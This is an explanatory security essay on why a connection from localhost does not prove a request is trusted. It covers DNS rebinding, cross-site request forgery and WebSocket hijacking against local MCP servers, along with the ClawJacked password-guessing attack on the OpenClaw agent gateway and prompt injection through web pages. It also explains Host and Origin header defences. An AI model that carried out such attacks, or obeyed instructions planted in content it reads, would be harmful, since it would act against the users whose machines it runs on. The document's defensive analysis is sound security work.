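# Why "local" does not mean "trusted" once an AI agent reads untrusted content

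## What a local connection is taken to prove

Local trust is the practice of accepting a request because it comes from the same computer as the program that receives it. For example, a database on a developer's laptop may answer queries from any other program on that laptop without a password. Web browsers made this decades-old practice riskier because they are local programs that run code written by strangers, and AI agents add to the risk because they read text written by strangers and may act on it. Both problems arise because the people who build local services take a local connection to prove more than it does.

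### Processes, ports and the loopback address

A process is a running program and the memory the operating system has given it. Each process runs under a user account, and on an ordinary desktop computer that account largely determines what the process can access. If Alice starts a text editor or a game, either one can open her files because it runs under her account. The operating system doesn't check whether a game needs to read her tax returns.

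Processes often talk to each other over network connections, even on a single machine. A network address identifies a machine, and a port number identifies a process on it. To receive connections, a program binds to an address and a port, which means it asks the operating system to pass it whatever arrives there. The loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1 and better known as localhost, lets a machine connect only to itself. Other devices on the network can therefore reach a service that binds to 0.0.0.0, shorthand for all of the machine's network interfaces, but not one that binds to 127.0.0.1. The developer in tianpan.co's *The MCP Server Your Team Forgot Was Running with Prod Credentials* (2026) had missed this difference, and any laptop on her coworking space's wifi could connect to her server.

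Binding a service to loopback blocks connections from other machines, and many developers add no further protection. Their attitude is summed up on tianpan.co as "localhost means me, and only me". The programs they expect to connect are mostly their own, such as a command-line tool or a dashboard. A password prompt would annoy the only person who uses the service, and if the password were saved in a file to avoid the prompt, every program in the same account could read it.

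### Agents and their local servers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which might read a file, query a database or fetch a web page. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to call it with. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

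Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. When the Model Context Protocol project (2026) released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. MCP's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host and each program that offers it tools or data a server, wherever that program runs. A server that gives an agent access to the user's files typically runs on the user's own machine.

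A local MCP server can get its messages in two ways. The host can start the server itself and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that the operating system gives every process. In that case, the program at the other end is the one that started the server. Or the server can bind to a port and wait for connections, in which case the caller could be any program that can reach the port. For servers of this kind, the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommend binding only to 127.0.0.1, which only local programs can reach, and authenticating every connection. The only compulsory check in those rules is of a header in which browsers name the website behind a request. This check is relevant even when only local programs can reach the server, because a browser is a local program that can carry messages for websites.

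OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own laptops, is a good example of how far developers will trust a local connection. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes its gateway, a local server that manages the agent's sessions and passes commands to the user's other devices. The gateway bound to localhost by default and required a password or a long random token, but it relaxed its other checks for local callers. It neither limited nor logged wrong password guesses from the loopback address. Users normally had to confirm when a new device asked to pair with the agent, but the gateway automatically approved devices that connected from localhost. The researchers could see why, since the command-line tool, the Mac app and the web dashboard all connect from localhost, and prompting users about their own tools would be tiresome. OpenClaw's developers shipped a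 fix within a day of hearing from Oasis Security that a web page could exploit these relaxed checks.

### What separates one website from another

The operating system sees a browser as Alice's program, whichever sites Alice has open. Keeping her bank's page apart from a page of cat pictures is therefore the browser's job, and the browser does it by origin. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as a triple:

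*o(w)* = (scheme, host name, port)

The scheme is the part before the colon, such as http or https. If an address gives no port, the default is 80 for http and 443 for https. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one page may read another page's data only if both pages have the same scheme, host and port. For a script on `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`, the results are as follows.

| Address of the other page | What differs | Same origin? |
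|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Only the path | Yes |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | Scheme and default port | No |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | Host name | No |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | Port | No |

By the same rule, two services on one laptop, at `http://localhost:3000` and `http://localhost:8080`, have different origins. The policy covers what scripts do by themselves. If Alice copies a number from one page and pastes it into another, she has authorised the transfer, and Wang and colleagues do not count it as a violation.

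The same-origin policy restricts what a page can read from another origin. The page can usually still send requests there, for example by embedding an image from a different site or submitting a form to one. The browser sends the request and receives the reply, but withholds the contents from the page's script unless the other server has opted in to sharing them. This protects secrets well, but it does much less about requests that change something, because the change has already happened by the time the browser withholds the reply.

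### The argument behind local trust

A developer who leaves the password off a loopback service is relying on an argument, though few would bother to write it down.

1. The sender is a program on this machine.
2. The user chose to run that program.
3. The program acts only on the user's instructions.

Therefore the service may treat the request as the user's own.

A local connection is evidence only that the sender is on this machine. It is good evidence of that, because operating systems ordinarily drop loopback traffic that arrives from outside. It does not reliably identify the program that is calling, or even include the name of the account running it. If Alice and Bob share a computer, a process that Bob starts can normally connect to a loopback port that Alice's service is using. The developer assumes, from a general sense of how computers work, that the user picked the program and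 that it does only what the user tells it, and for a long time those assumptions were reasonable.

### Why vendors trust whatever runs as the user

The best defence of those guesses comes from people who have to answer vulnerability reports. In Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, the Chrome security team explains why it rejects reports that assume an attacker is already logged in as the victim or can run software with the victim's privileges. Such an attacker can replace program files, change settings and read any data the account owns, so Chrome cannot offer a serious guarantee against them. The team applies this reasoning beyond browsers, writing that "all applications must trust the physically-local user." It treats an infected machine the same way because the attacker's code, even if the attacker is far away, runs as the user and can do anything the user can do. Microsoft Edge's *Browser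 Security Bugs that Aren't* has the same exclusion and extends it to modern browsers in general.

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, has argued since 2006 that even a serious bug is a security hole only if it lets someone do something they could not do before, which security engineers call elevation of privilege. He first made the argument in a Microsoft blog post, *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, whose title he has reused for a long series. His first example is a program that crashes in an exploitable way when someone types a very long file name into it. With effort, a person could craft a name that makes the program execute code of their choosing. Chen lists seven steps for doing this, from compiling the code to encoding it as typeable text, then points out that it is easier to write a program and run it, which anyone who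 can type into the first program can already do. He compares the supposed attack to a burglar who gets in by unlocking the windows from the inside.

The later posts turn this reasoning into standard questions. Chen (2023), in a post on modified user files, asks who the attacker is, who the victim is and what the attacker has gained. He was responding to a report that a program would run an arbitrary command if someone edited its configuration file. But only the user or an administrator can edit that file. An attacker who is the user is attacking himself, and could more easily put a script in the Startup folder. Another report, discussed in Chen's Trojan-horse post of the same month, described an attack that works only if the victim double-clicks a malicious program. Once the victim does that, the attacker has already succeeded. Such reports keep coming, and Chen (2026), in a post on administrative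 settings, rebutted one that treated administrators' ability to switch off security features as a vulnerability. He later found that he had already published the same rebuttal.

Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, last revised in October 2024, turn this way of thinking into policy. They set out which reported flaws get a security update. By default, a flaw qualifies only if it is severe enough and defeats the purpose of a security boundary or a security feature. A security boundary separates code and data "with different levels of trust". Microsoft's list includes the boundary between the device and the network, the one between users, and the one that keeps an unauthorised website from breaking the same-origin policy. User Account Control, the prompt that asks for consent before a system-wide change, is not on the list. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, meaning that it helps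 but that a way to bypass it does not by default qualify for an update.

Microsoft's list includes a boundary between processes, which is consistent with Chen's point. Microsoft promises only that an *unauthorised* process cannot tamper with another, and one of Alice's ordinary programs usually has authority over the others. (A program that Windows runs in a restricted sandbox is different, and has its own boundary on the list.) The list has no entry for the loopback address, and Microsoft does not consider a component a boundary unless the company has named it as one. A developer who treats arrival over loopback as proof that the sender can be trusted is therefore relying on a boundary that Microsoft never undertook to defend.

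The vendors are right about malware, though. If a hostile program is running in Alice's account, a password on her local database will not protect the data. The program can read the password from the file where she keeps it, or replace the software she types it into. Adding checks to every local service to try to stop such a program would mostly produce more prompts for users.

The premise that the user chose to run a program fails when the program is malware, which she either didn't choose or didn't recognize. It also fails on shared machines, where somebody else may have started the program. Vendors know this and address it by other means. The Chromium FAQ recommends a separate account for each person and a screen lock. For public computers, it offers almost nothing beyond the advice to assume that everything done there will become public. Separate accounts protect Alice's files from Bob,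 but they do less to protect her loopback services because Bob's programs can still reach them.

### When the program is legitimate and the words are not

The vendors are right that defending one more program is pointless against an attacker who can already run code as the user. But the developer who leaves a loopback service unprotected needs a stronger claim, that anyone who can cause a local program to send a request already has the user's power. That does not follow, because a stranger who cannot run code in Alice's account or open her files may still be able to influence what one of her programs does. The password in the file would protect the service from that stranger.

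The day after his first post, Chen took up this problem in Microsoft's *Subtle ways your innocent program can be Internet-facing* (2006). He imagines a program, litware.exe, that opens files of a certain type and never contacts the internet itself. When a user double-clicks one of these files, Windows starts litware and passes it the file's name. Suppose the developer forgot to put quotation marks around the placeholder for that name. An attacker puts a file on a public server, with "-uninstall" in the middle of its name, and persuades the user to double-click it. Litware splits the name at the spaces, treats "-uninstall" as a command, and uninstalls itself.

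This attack passes Chen's own test. The attacker is someone on the internet, the victim is the user, and the attacker has removed a program from a machine he had no access to. Litware was a local program that the user had installed on purpose, but the assumption that it acts only on the user's instructions was wrong.

A pair of quotation marks fixes Litware's bug. A browser is harder to secure because it is designed to run scripts from strangers. An agent is harder still because the user asks it to read a web page or an email, and it may mistake a sentence there for an order, a failure known as prompt injection. In the part of the Chromium FAQ on AI features, the Chrome team trusts whatever a person enters into those features, even text that someone tricked the person into pasting. But if the content of a web page leads the AI to leak information or take an action the user did not intend,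 the team may treat that as a security issue. In both cases, the same browser runs on the same machine under the same account, and its requests reach a local service from the same loopback address. What should the service do with a request when the user trusts the program that sent it but a stranger supplied the instruction?

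## How DNS rebinding lets a remote page talk to a local service

DNS rebinding is a browser attack that long predates AI agents. A remote web page uses the visitor's browser to reach a service on the visitor's machine and read the reply. This works because browsers tell websites apart by name, while connections go to numeric addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses, and the owner of a name can point it at a new address at any time, including 127.0.0.1, which the visitor's computer uses to refer to itself.

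### One name, two addresses

Suppose Alice runs a notes program whose server listens on 127.0.0.1, port 8080, and requires no password. An attacker owns attacker.com and runs both its DNS server and a web server at 203.0.113.10.

1. Alice visits a page with an invisible frame from `http://attacker.com:8080`. Her browser looks up attacker.com. The attacker's DNS server answers 203.0.113.10 and marks the answer as valid for only a second.
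2. The browser connects to 203.0.113.10, downloads the attacker's page and runs its script. The script's origin is (http, attacker.com, 8080).
3. The script waits a little and requests `http://attacker.com:8080/notes`. The old answer has expired, so the browser looks up the name again. This time the DNS server answers 127.0.0.1.
4. The browser connects to port 8080 on 127.0.0.1, where Alice's notes server is listening. The server sees a local connection and sends the notes.
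5. The scheme, host name and port of the reply all match the script's origin, so the browser lets the script read the notes. The script sends them to the attacker.

The attacker serves his page from port 8080 because the port is part of the origin and has to match the one Alice's server uses. The origin doesn't include the IP address, so the browser treats his server and Alice's as one website.

DNS rebinding doesn't require breaking into a DNS server. It also defeats DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to let a browser's resolver (the server that looks up names for it) detect forged DNS answers. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) points out that the attacker owns attacker.com and can legitimately sign any answer about it, including one that gives its address as 127.0.0.1.

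### The Java attack of 1996

The earliest version used Java applets, small programs that a browser downloaded and ran. An applet was supposed to open network connections only to the server it came from. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found that Netscape's browser and Sun's Java software enforced this rule badly. Java looked up every address of the server that had supplied the applet and every address of the machine the applet was trying to reach. If the two lists shared an address, it allowed the connection. But the applet supplied the name used for the second lookup, so an attacker could use a name in his own domain and list any addresses he liked for it.

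Gary McGraw and Edward Felten give an example in "Jumping the Firewall," part of their book *Securing Java*. An applet from www.attacker.org, at 172.16.16.16, asks to connect to bogus.attacker.org. The attacker's DNS server returns two addresses for that name, 10.10.10.2 and 172.16.16.16. Java approves the connection because the second address matches the applet's source, but then connects to the first, which belongs to a machine inside the victim's company. The company's firewall doesn't block this because it filters traffic from outside, and the connection starts from an employee's computer.

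To demonstrate this, Dean and colleagues wrote an applet that used an old hole in the mail program sendmail to run commands on a Unix machine. Steve Gibbons had independently found the same flaw and reported it to Sun about four weeks before the Princeton group's announcement. According to Securing Java, Sun and Netscape promised a fix only after *USA Today* ran the story, but delivered it quickly. The fix made Java store the numeric address that the applet came from and allow connections only to that address.

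This attack supplied both addresses at once. By 2002, researchers had extended it to JavaScript and to domain names whose DNS answers change over time.

### Why pinning failed

Browser makers tried a fix similar to Java's, called pinning, in which the browser keeps using the first address it gets for a name even after the DNS answer expires. If Alice's browser had pinned attacker.com to 203.0.113.10, the script's second request would have gone back to the attacker's own server. Netscape pinned each name for as long as the page was open. Internet Explorer did much the same, though a Microsoft engineer later said this was an accident, not a security measure, as Johns, Lekies and Stock recount in *Eradicating DNS Rebinding with the Extended Same-Origin Policy*.

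Legitimate websites also change addresses. They may spread visitors over several servers or move them when one breaks down, so a browser that always used the first address it received would sometimes keep trying a server that no longer worked. Jackson and colleagues took the 336 host names that supplied content to the home pages of 100 popular sites and looked each one up every ten minutes for a day. They found more than one address for 42% of the names.

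Browsers released their pins when a server seemed to have failed, and an attacker can make his own server fail whenever he wants. Internet Explorer 6 pinned for 30 minutes, but dropped the pin after about a second if the page tried to load an image from a closed port on attacker.com. Internet Explorer 7 also pinned for 30 minutes, but the attacker could supply two addresses from the start and refuse the second connection to his own, and the browser would switch to the other within a second. Opera 9 took four seconds to trick. Safari 3 pinned for only one second.

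Attackers could also exploit plug-ins such as Java and Flash, which could look up names themselves and did not share the browser's pins. An attacker could get the browser to pin attacker.com to his own server while Java pinned the same name to the target.

Closing the browser also erased its pinned addresses, but not necessarily its cached pages. Johns and colleagues made a malicious page store itself in HTML5's offline cache. When the victim returned to the page, the browser loaded it from the cache without contacting the attacker's server, so it had no pinned address. The script's next request triggered a new DNS lookup, which the attacker could answer with the target's address. The method worked in all the major browsers of the time.

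Jackson and colleagues also considered having browsers make the IP address part of the origin. But this would break a long-running web application such as Gmail whenever its name moved to a new server, and a browser behind a web proxy often doesn't know which address it is talking to.

### Sixty thousand advertisements

Jackson and colleagues at Stanford tested how many browsers an attacker could reach this way. On three nights in April 2007, they ran a Flash advertisement on a commercial network. They paid 50 cents per thousand impressions (displays of the ad to a visitor), or about $30 in total. The ad tried to rebind a name from one machine in their laboratory to another and fetch a document from the second machine. Visitors didn't have to click on anything.

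After discarding some data because of a misconfigured server, the researchers counted 50,951 impressions. The attack succeeded on 30,636 of them, or 60%, from 27,480 IP addresses. The median successful attack gave them 32 seconds of access to the visitor's network connection before the visitor left the page, and a quarter lasted more than 256 seconds. A few people left the page open for a day and a half.

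About 54% of impressions yielded a new address. At that rate, an attacker would have needed about 185,000 impressions to hijack 100,000 addresses, which would have cost about $93 at the network's price. The paper gives the cost as under $100.

The experiment measured how many browsers would follow a name to a second address. It did not test for services on the visitors' machines, so it doesn't show how many had one worth attacking. It also relied on Flash, which no current browser runs. Flash allowed raw connections that could carry any kind of traffic, including spam email, and it completed the attack in a fifth of a second.

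DNS rebinding can still reach many local services now that Flash is gone, because those services accept web requests, the only kind a browser can send without a plug-in. The attack took about a second without any plug-in in the tested versions of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari.

### Transmission and Blizzard

Tavis Ormandy's *transmission* (January 2018), a post to a security mailing list, showed that the attack still worked in Chrome and Firefox. It targeted Transmission, a program for downloading files over BitTorrent. The program's background process listens on port 9091 and by default accepts commands only from the same machine.

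Transmission's developers knew that any website could send requests to that port, so they required each command to carry a session number in a special header. A program that didn't know the number could send a request without it and receive an error message containing the right value. The same-origin policy was supposed to keep hostile pages from learning the number, because they could trigger the error message but couldn't read it.

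After rebinding, the page could read it. Ormandy's page could then change the download folder to the user's home directory and add a torrent containing a file named `.bashrc`, which holds commands that run when the user opens a terminal. This would let the stranger who showed Alice the web page run programs in her account.

Ormandy found the same design in a tool that Blizzard installed alongside all its games. Exploit-DB's *Blizzard Update Agent* (2018) reproduces his report. The tool listened on port 1120 for commands to install, remove and update software. Nearly every command needed an authorization token, but one address on the server returned the token to any caller that requested it. Here too, the check established only that the caller could read the server's replies.

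A password would have protected both services, because neither would have given it out. Even a user who had already logged in would have been safe. As Johns and colleagues note, the browser stores login cookies under the name of the site that set them, so it doesn't attach the local service's cookies to a request for attacker.com.

In Blizzard's first repair, the tool looked up which program was calling, computed a short code from the program's name and compared it with a list of banned programs. Ormandy had suggested a list of permitted host names instead, and complained, in remarks that Pierluigi Paganini reported on Security Affairs, that "apparently that solution was too elegant and simple." Banning programs by name would miss any browser that Blizzard had forgotten to list. It also treats the browser as at fault, although Alice chose to run it and it was working as designed. Blizzard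 then told Ormandy that it was already testing a host-name check, according to TechTarget's *Blizzard security flaw should put game developers on notice*.

### Checking the Host header

The check that Ormandy wanted uses a line that browsers already send. Every web request includes a Host header with the name and port from the address being requested, so that one server can run several websites. When Alice's browser connected to her notes server in the example above, its request contained this line:

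`Host: attacker.com:8080`

The notes server could have detected the attack because the request was addressed to attacker.com, which is not one of the server's names. This check is easy for a local service because callers should address it only as localhost, 127.0.0.1 or the IPv6 equivalent, ::1. Jackson and colleagues noted that the check is harder for home routers, which often have no record of their own names.

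The official Python SDK for writing MCP servers contains a typical version, in Model Context Protocol's *transport_security*. In plain words, it checks the Host header as follows.

```
1  If there is no Host header, reject the request.
2  If the header exactly matches an allowed entry, accept it.
3  For each allowed entry ending in ":*",
4      accept if the header begins with that name and a colon.
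5  Otherwise, reject.
```

Line 1 rejects requests that leave the header out, which browsers never do. Line 2 handles a fixed name and port, such as `localhost:8080`. Lines 3 and 4 let a developer write `localhost:*` to allow any port, because local tools often change theirs. Without the colon in line 4, `localhost.attacker.com:8080` would also begin with an allowed name, and the attacker can create that name in his own domain. Line 5 rejects everything else, including `attacker.com:8080`. The server replies with error 421, which means the request reached the wrong server, and no tool runs.

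Checking the Host header works because the browser sets it. Scripts can set many other request headers, but not this one. If a browser's request arrives with `localhost:8080` in the header, the browser was contacting the service under its local name, and only pages from that same origin can read the reply unless the service has agreed to share it. Old versions of Flash and Java let attackers forge the header, so the check became stronger when those plug-ins disappeared.

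The header check still has to cover everything. CUPS, the printing system on many Unix machines, had such a check, but Johns and colleagues found that it was incomplete and let them read part of its data. They trace rebinding to a mismatch in the same-origin policy, which exists to protect servers but relies on DNS records that the server's owner may not control. They proposed that servers send the browser the origins they belong to, and implemented this in Chromium with 34 lines of code.

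Another defence is to filter DNS answers. The Stanford group wrote dnswall, a 300-line program that stops outside names from resolving to internal addresses, and several makers of open-source firewalls adopted the idea. Chrome now also asks for permission before a website connects to a local address. Both help, but the developer of a local service can't count on every user having them, whereas the Host check is part of the service itself.

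### The same hole in the MCP kits

When developers began writing local servers for AI agents, DNS rebinding was already more than twenty years old and could be fixed with a few lines of code. The Model Context Protocol requires only one check, of the browser's Origin header, specifically to prevent DNS rebinding. Yet the official SDKs for five programming languages all shipped without working protection by default.

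| Kit | Before the fix | First fixed version | Year of the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Protection off by default | 1.24.0 | 2025 |
| Python | Protection off by default | 1.23.0 | 2025 |
| Go | Protection off by default | 1.4.0 | 2026 |
| Java | No check of the Origin header | 1.0.0 | 2026 |
| Rust | No check of the Host header | 1.4.0 | 2026 |

OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), on the TypeScript kit, describes a server that runs on localhost, accepts web requests and has no authentication. A malicious site could call the server's tools on the user's behalf. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66416* and OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describe the same flaw under much the same conditions in the Python and Go kits. Servers that exchange messages with the host over standard input and output were safe because a browser cannot connect to them.

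The harm an attacker can do depends on the tools the server offers. GitHub's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026), the advisory for the Java kit, warns that the attacker can make any tool call as though they were an AI agent running on the machine. If the server offers a shell or access to files, the attack can extend to running arbitrary code, according to GitHub's *GHSA-89VP-X53W-74FX* (2026), the advisory for the Rust kit. The web page calls the tools in place of the agent, so the agent's model is not involved.

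A comment in the Python code gives one reason the kits left out such a well-known check. When a developer supplies no security settings, the component leaves protection off "for backwards compatibility". A strict default could lock out users who reach an existing server under a name its developer didn't think to list. The fixed kit turns the check on when a developer creates a server on a loopback address, where the list of valid names is short.

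MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, also added a defence against DNS rebinding. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), version 0.25.0 let users list the permitted hosts, but the default was an asterisk, which permits all hosts. The server prints a warning when it starts with that setting. The default avoids breaking anyone's set-up, but it leaves everyone who doesn't read the warning exposed.

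Even the repaired kits don't protect every server. According to GitLab's advisory database, the TypeScript fix covers servers created with the kit's own set-up function. Developers who built their servers by hand must add the Host check themselves.

Rebinding can expose local models as well as tools. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows configuration of NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw that exposed Ollama, a program for running language models locally, without authentication. A web page could use rebinding to plant instructions in the model that remained after the page was closed.

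The first two premises of the argument for local trust held in these attacks. The request came from a program on Alice's machine, a browser she had chosen to run. The third premise, that the program acts only on the user's instructions, was false. Alice asked to see a web page, but her browser also sent her local service a request written by a stranger.

The Host check shows only which name the browser was contacting, so a stranger's request can pass it by using the right name. RustSec, which publishes security advisories for Rust software, describes this problem in dynoxide, a database program built on the Rust kit. Without any DNS rebinding, a hostile page could send a request straight to the loopback address, and the Host header would match because the browser was contacting that address. The page couldn't read the reply, but it could still delete items through one of dynoxide's tools.

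## How forged requests reach local services

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a page on one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site or service, which carries it out as though the visitor had asked for it. A web page can delete items from a dynoxide database this way without reading the database's reply. The browser withholds the reply under the same-origin policy, but the database has already deleted the items. DNS rebinding differs in that it makes the browser treat the attacker's page and the target service as the same site, so the page can also read the reply.

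Suppose Alice's notes program, on port 8080 of her laptop, deletes notes when a browser submits a form to `/delete`.

1. Alice opens a page on attacker.com. It contains an invisible form that points to `http://localhost:8080/delete`.
2. The page's script submits the form. Alice doesn't click on anything.
3. Her browser connects to 127.0.0.1 and sends the form, with `localhost:8080` in the Host header.
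4. The notes server sees a local connection and a correct Host header, and deletes the notes.
5. The server confirms the deletion. The browser keeps this reply from the script, which has no use for it.

Browsers send such requests because much of the web depends on them. A shop's page may submit a form to a payment company, and a news site may load its images from somebody else's server.

| | DNS rebinding | Forged request |
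|---|---|---|
| Address the page contacts | `http://attacker.com:8080` | `http://localhost:8080` |
| Host header | `attacker.com:8080` | `localhost:8080` |
| Cookies the browser may attach | Those of attacker.com | Those of the local service |
| Can the page read the reply? | Yes | No, unless the service allows it |
| Does a Host check stop it? | Yes | No |

### What a page borrows from the browser

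Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) explain in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* that a hostile page gains the network position of the browser that displays it. A browser inside a company can reach machines that the firewall hides from outsiders, and its requests carry the user's IP address, which some services accept as identification. A loopback service is the extreme case, because no other machine can reach it.

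The page can also use the browser's stored credentials. When Alice logs in to a site, the site gives her browser a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests to that site. In late 2007, Gmail had a flaw that let a malicious site send requests that Gmail treated as part of the visitor's session. Barth and colleagues recount that an attacker used the flaw to add a mail-forwarding filter to David Airey's account and then took over his web domain, though a footnote adds that Airey later repudiated the story.

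Forgery is more dangerous than rebinding for someone who has already logged in to a local service, because the browser may send the service's cookie with a forged request, which is addressed to localhost. After rebinding, the browser omits that cookie because the request is addressed to the attacker's domain. Browsers now withhold cookies from many requests that another site starts, but this doesn't protect a service that doesn't require a login.

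Finally, a page can change what the browser stores, because the browser acts on a site's reply even when it hides that reply from the page. Barth and colleagues described an attack that uses this, called login CSRF, in which the page logs the visitor in to an honest site with the attacker's username and password. In their PayPal example, a shopper logs in to PayPal to pay a malicious merchant, and the merchant's page then silently logs the shopper in to the merchant's own PayPal account. When the shopper adds a credit card to pay for the purchase, it is added to the merchant's account. The same attack on Google stored a victim's searches in a history that the attacker could read. The attack doesn't require the victim's password, so a stronger password would not prevent it.

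This takes little money or skill. A domain name, a certificate and a web server cost $10 in total, according to the paper. Some attackers need only permission to post a picture on a forum. Browsers fetch pictures with GET requests, which are meant for reading, but some servers wrongly let these requests change things. If the picture's address is a command to such a server, the browser of everyone who views the forum page sends that command.

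### Tokens, referrers and custom headers

Sites in 2008 had three common defences, and Barth and colleagues found fault with all of them.

The most popular defense against forged requests was a secret token. The server puts a hard-to-guess value into its own pages, and its forms send the value back. A page on attacker.com can copy the form but can't read the token, so the server rejects the forged request. Transmission's session number served the same purpose until DNS rebinding let a hostile page read it.

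Tokens are easy to get wrong. Each has to belong to a particular visitor's session, or an attacker could obtain one for himself and put it in the forged form. A site can tie tokens to sessions without storing a list by computing each token from the visitor's session number and a secret key. A tool called NoForge added tokens to existing sites automatically, but it attached them to every link on a page, including links to other sites. Anyone who posted a link to their own site on a forum would receive the token of each user who clicked on it. Developers also tended to leave login forms unprotected, since a visitor who hasn't logged in has no session to tie a token to.

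Another defence used the Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard), which gives the address of the page that led to a request. A server can reject requests that come from another site's page, but it must also decide whether to accept requests without the header. Facebook's login form accepted them. No major browser sent the header from a page with an ftp address, so an attacker could redirect a visitor to such a page and forge the login from there. Rejecting requests without the header is safe but shuts out anyone whose browser or network removes it.

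To find out how many people that would be, Barth and colleagues bought advertisements, as two of them had done for the rebinding study a year earlier. In April 2008 they spent $100 on each of two ad networks and got 283,945 impressions from 163,767 IP addresses. Each ad sent a series of requests, some encrypted and some not, to servers in their laboratory. The header was absent or wrong for roughly 3% to 11% of users on unencrypted connections and for 0.05% to 0.22% on encrypted ones.

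The gap suggested that equipment on the network, such as company proxies, was removing the Referer header, since such equipment can edit unencrypted traffic but usually not encrypted traffic. As further evidence, scripts in the ads could often still read a referring address that was missing from the request when it reached the laboratory. Barth and colleagues thought the header was being removed for privacy, because it can reveal a person's search terms or the name of a confidential page on a company's internal site. They concluded that an encrypted site could reject requests without the header and turn away few real users, but an unencrypted site would turn away too many.

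The remaining defence was a custom header. A browser lets a page's script add one to requests to the page's own site, but not to another site unless that site allows it. The server can therefore reject requests that lack the header, whose value needn't be secret. In the experiment, such headers arrived about 99.9% of the time or better. An ordinary form can't add headers, so every request that changes something must come from a script. This is awkward for a large website, but seems a minor inconvenience for a local tool whose developer also writes the dashboard and the command-line program that call it.

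### The Origin header

Barth and colleagues proposed that browsers label these requests themselves. With each POST request, the kind meant for changing things, the browser would send an Origin header containing the scheme, host and port of the page that started it. In Alice's case the header would be:

`Origin: http://attacker.com`

The `Origin` header identifies the site a request came from but leaves out the rest of the page's address, so network administrators have little reason to strip it. If the browser can't determine the origin, it sends `null` instead of dropping the header. Servers have to tolerate old browsers that never send the header, so an attacker who could make a new browser omit it could pass that browser off as an old one.

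To defend itself with the Origin header, a server must never change anything in response to a GET request, and it must reject any POST request whose Origin header is `null` or names a site it doesn't accept. Barth and colleagues added the header to WebKit, the engine inside Safari, with an eight-line patch. Their server-side defense took three lines of firewall rules, one for the Host header and two for the Origin header.

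Those rules require checking both headers because each catches an attack that the other can miss. The Host header gives the name the browser was contacting, which exposes rebinding, and the Origin header gives the site that started the request, which exposes forgery. In 2008 browsers, a page that had used rebinding could spoof the Origin header on some requests, so the paper recommended that services relying on network position also check the Host header.

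Requests without an Origin header are still difficult for a local service to handle, though old browsers are no longer the main reason. Command-line tools and desktop apps don't normally send the header, so a developer who wants to support them has to accept requests without it and find another way to identify the caller.

### WebSockets leave the decision to the server

An ordinary web request gets one reply and is finished. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that either side can send messages at any time, which suits chat programs, games and agents. It starts as a web request asking the server to switch protocols. If Alice's notes program used one, a hostile page's opening request would include these lines:

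```
GET /notes HTTP/1.1
Host: localhost:8080
Upgrade: websocket
Connection: Upgrade
Origin: http://attacker.com
```

If the server accepts the connection, it answers with status code 101. From then on, the browser passes every message it receives to the page's script, even if the page has a different origin. The browser sends the Origin header but relies on the server to reject unwanted origins. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026), a paper from Oasis Security, reports that most servers don't check the header.

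A forged WebSocket connection, which security engineers call cross-site WebSocket hijacking, is worse than a forged form submission because the attacker's page can send messages to the local service and read all the replies. The attacker doesn't have to manipulate DNS to do this.

*The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), the standard that defines these connections, requires browsers to send the Origin header. It recommends that a server meant only for certain sites compare the header with the sites it expects and refuse others with error 403. It doesn't require this check, perhaps because some services accept connections from any page.

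The WebSocket standard requires the browser to send a random key and the server to return a code computed from it. A correct code shows that the server supports WebSockets, which stops a page from using one to send commands to a server that doesn't, such as a mail server. It doesn't show that the server is set up to accept connections from that page's site. A server that doesn't check origins will return the correct code even when the request comes from a page on attacker.com.

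The official Python kit for MCP servers had this problem until 2026. Its other ways of accepting web connections could check the Host and Origin headers, at least if a developer turned the checks on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) records that the kit's WebSocket component, already deprecated, checked neither header and had no setting to turn the checks on. The fix added that setting but left it off by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* warns that upgrading without turning it on changes nothing. Version 2 of the kit removes the component.

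### Guessing OpenClaw's password from a web page

OpenClaw's gateway checked the Origin header, but only for some callers. This allowed an attack, often called ClawJacked, that Oasis Security published in February 2026. The attack only required someone whose gateway used a password to visit a web page in an ordinary browser.

The gateway listens for WebSocket connections on port 18789. Each caller sends one of a fixed set of names, such as `openclaw-control-ui` for the web dashboard or `cli` for the command-line tool. Luz found that the gateway checked the origin only of callers that sent the name of the dashboard or the chat widget. The other callers were exempt because command-line tools and phone apps don't run in a browser and so have no origin to check. But a caller can send any name in the set, so a script on a hostile page could send `cli`, and the gateway would ignore the Origin header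 in which the browser had identified the hostile site.

The script still had to guess the password. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and imposed a five-minute lockout on anyone who exceeded that, but it exempted loopback connections, including those from scripts in Alice's browser. In the laboratory, Luz's script made more than 300 guesses a second, even though each one required a new connection and a cryptographic signature.

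At that speed, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute. At ten guesses a minute, it would take almost 17 hours, and the hostile page would have to stay open throughout, which is longer than people usually stay. The median attack in the Stanford rebinding experiment lasted 32 seconds, which would allow about 9,600 guesses with the exemption and ten without it.

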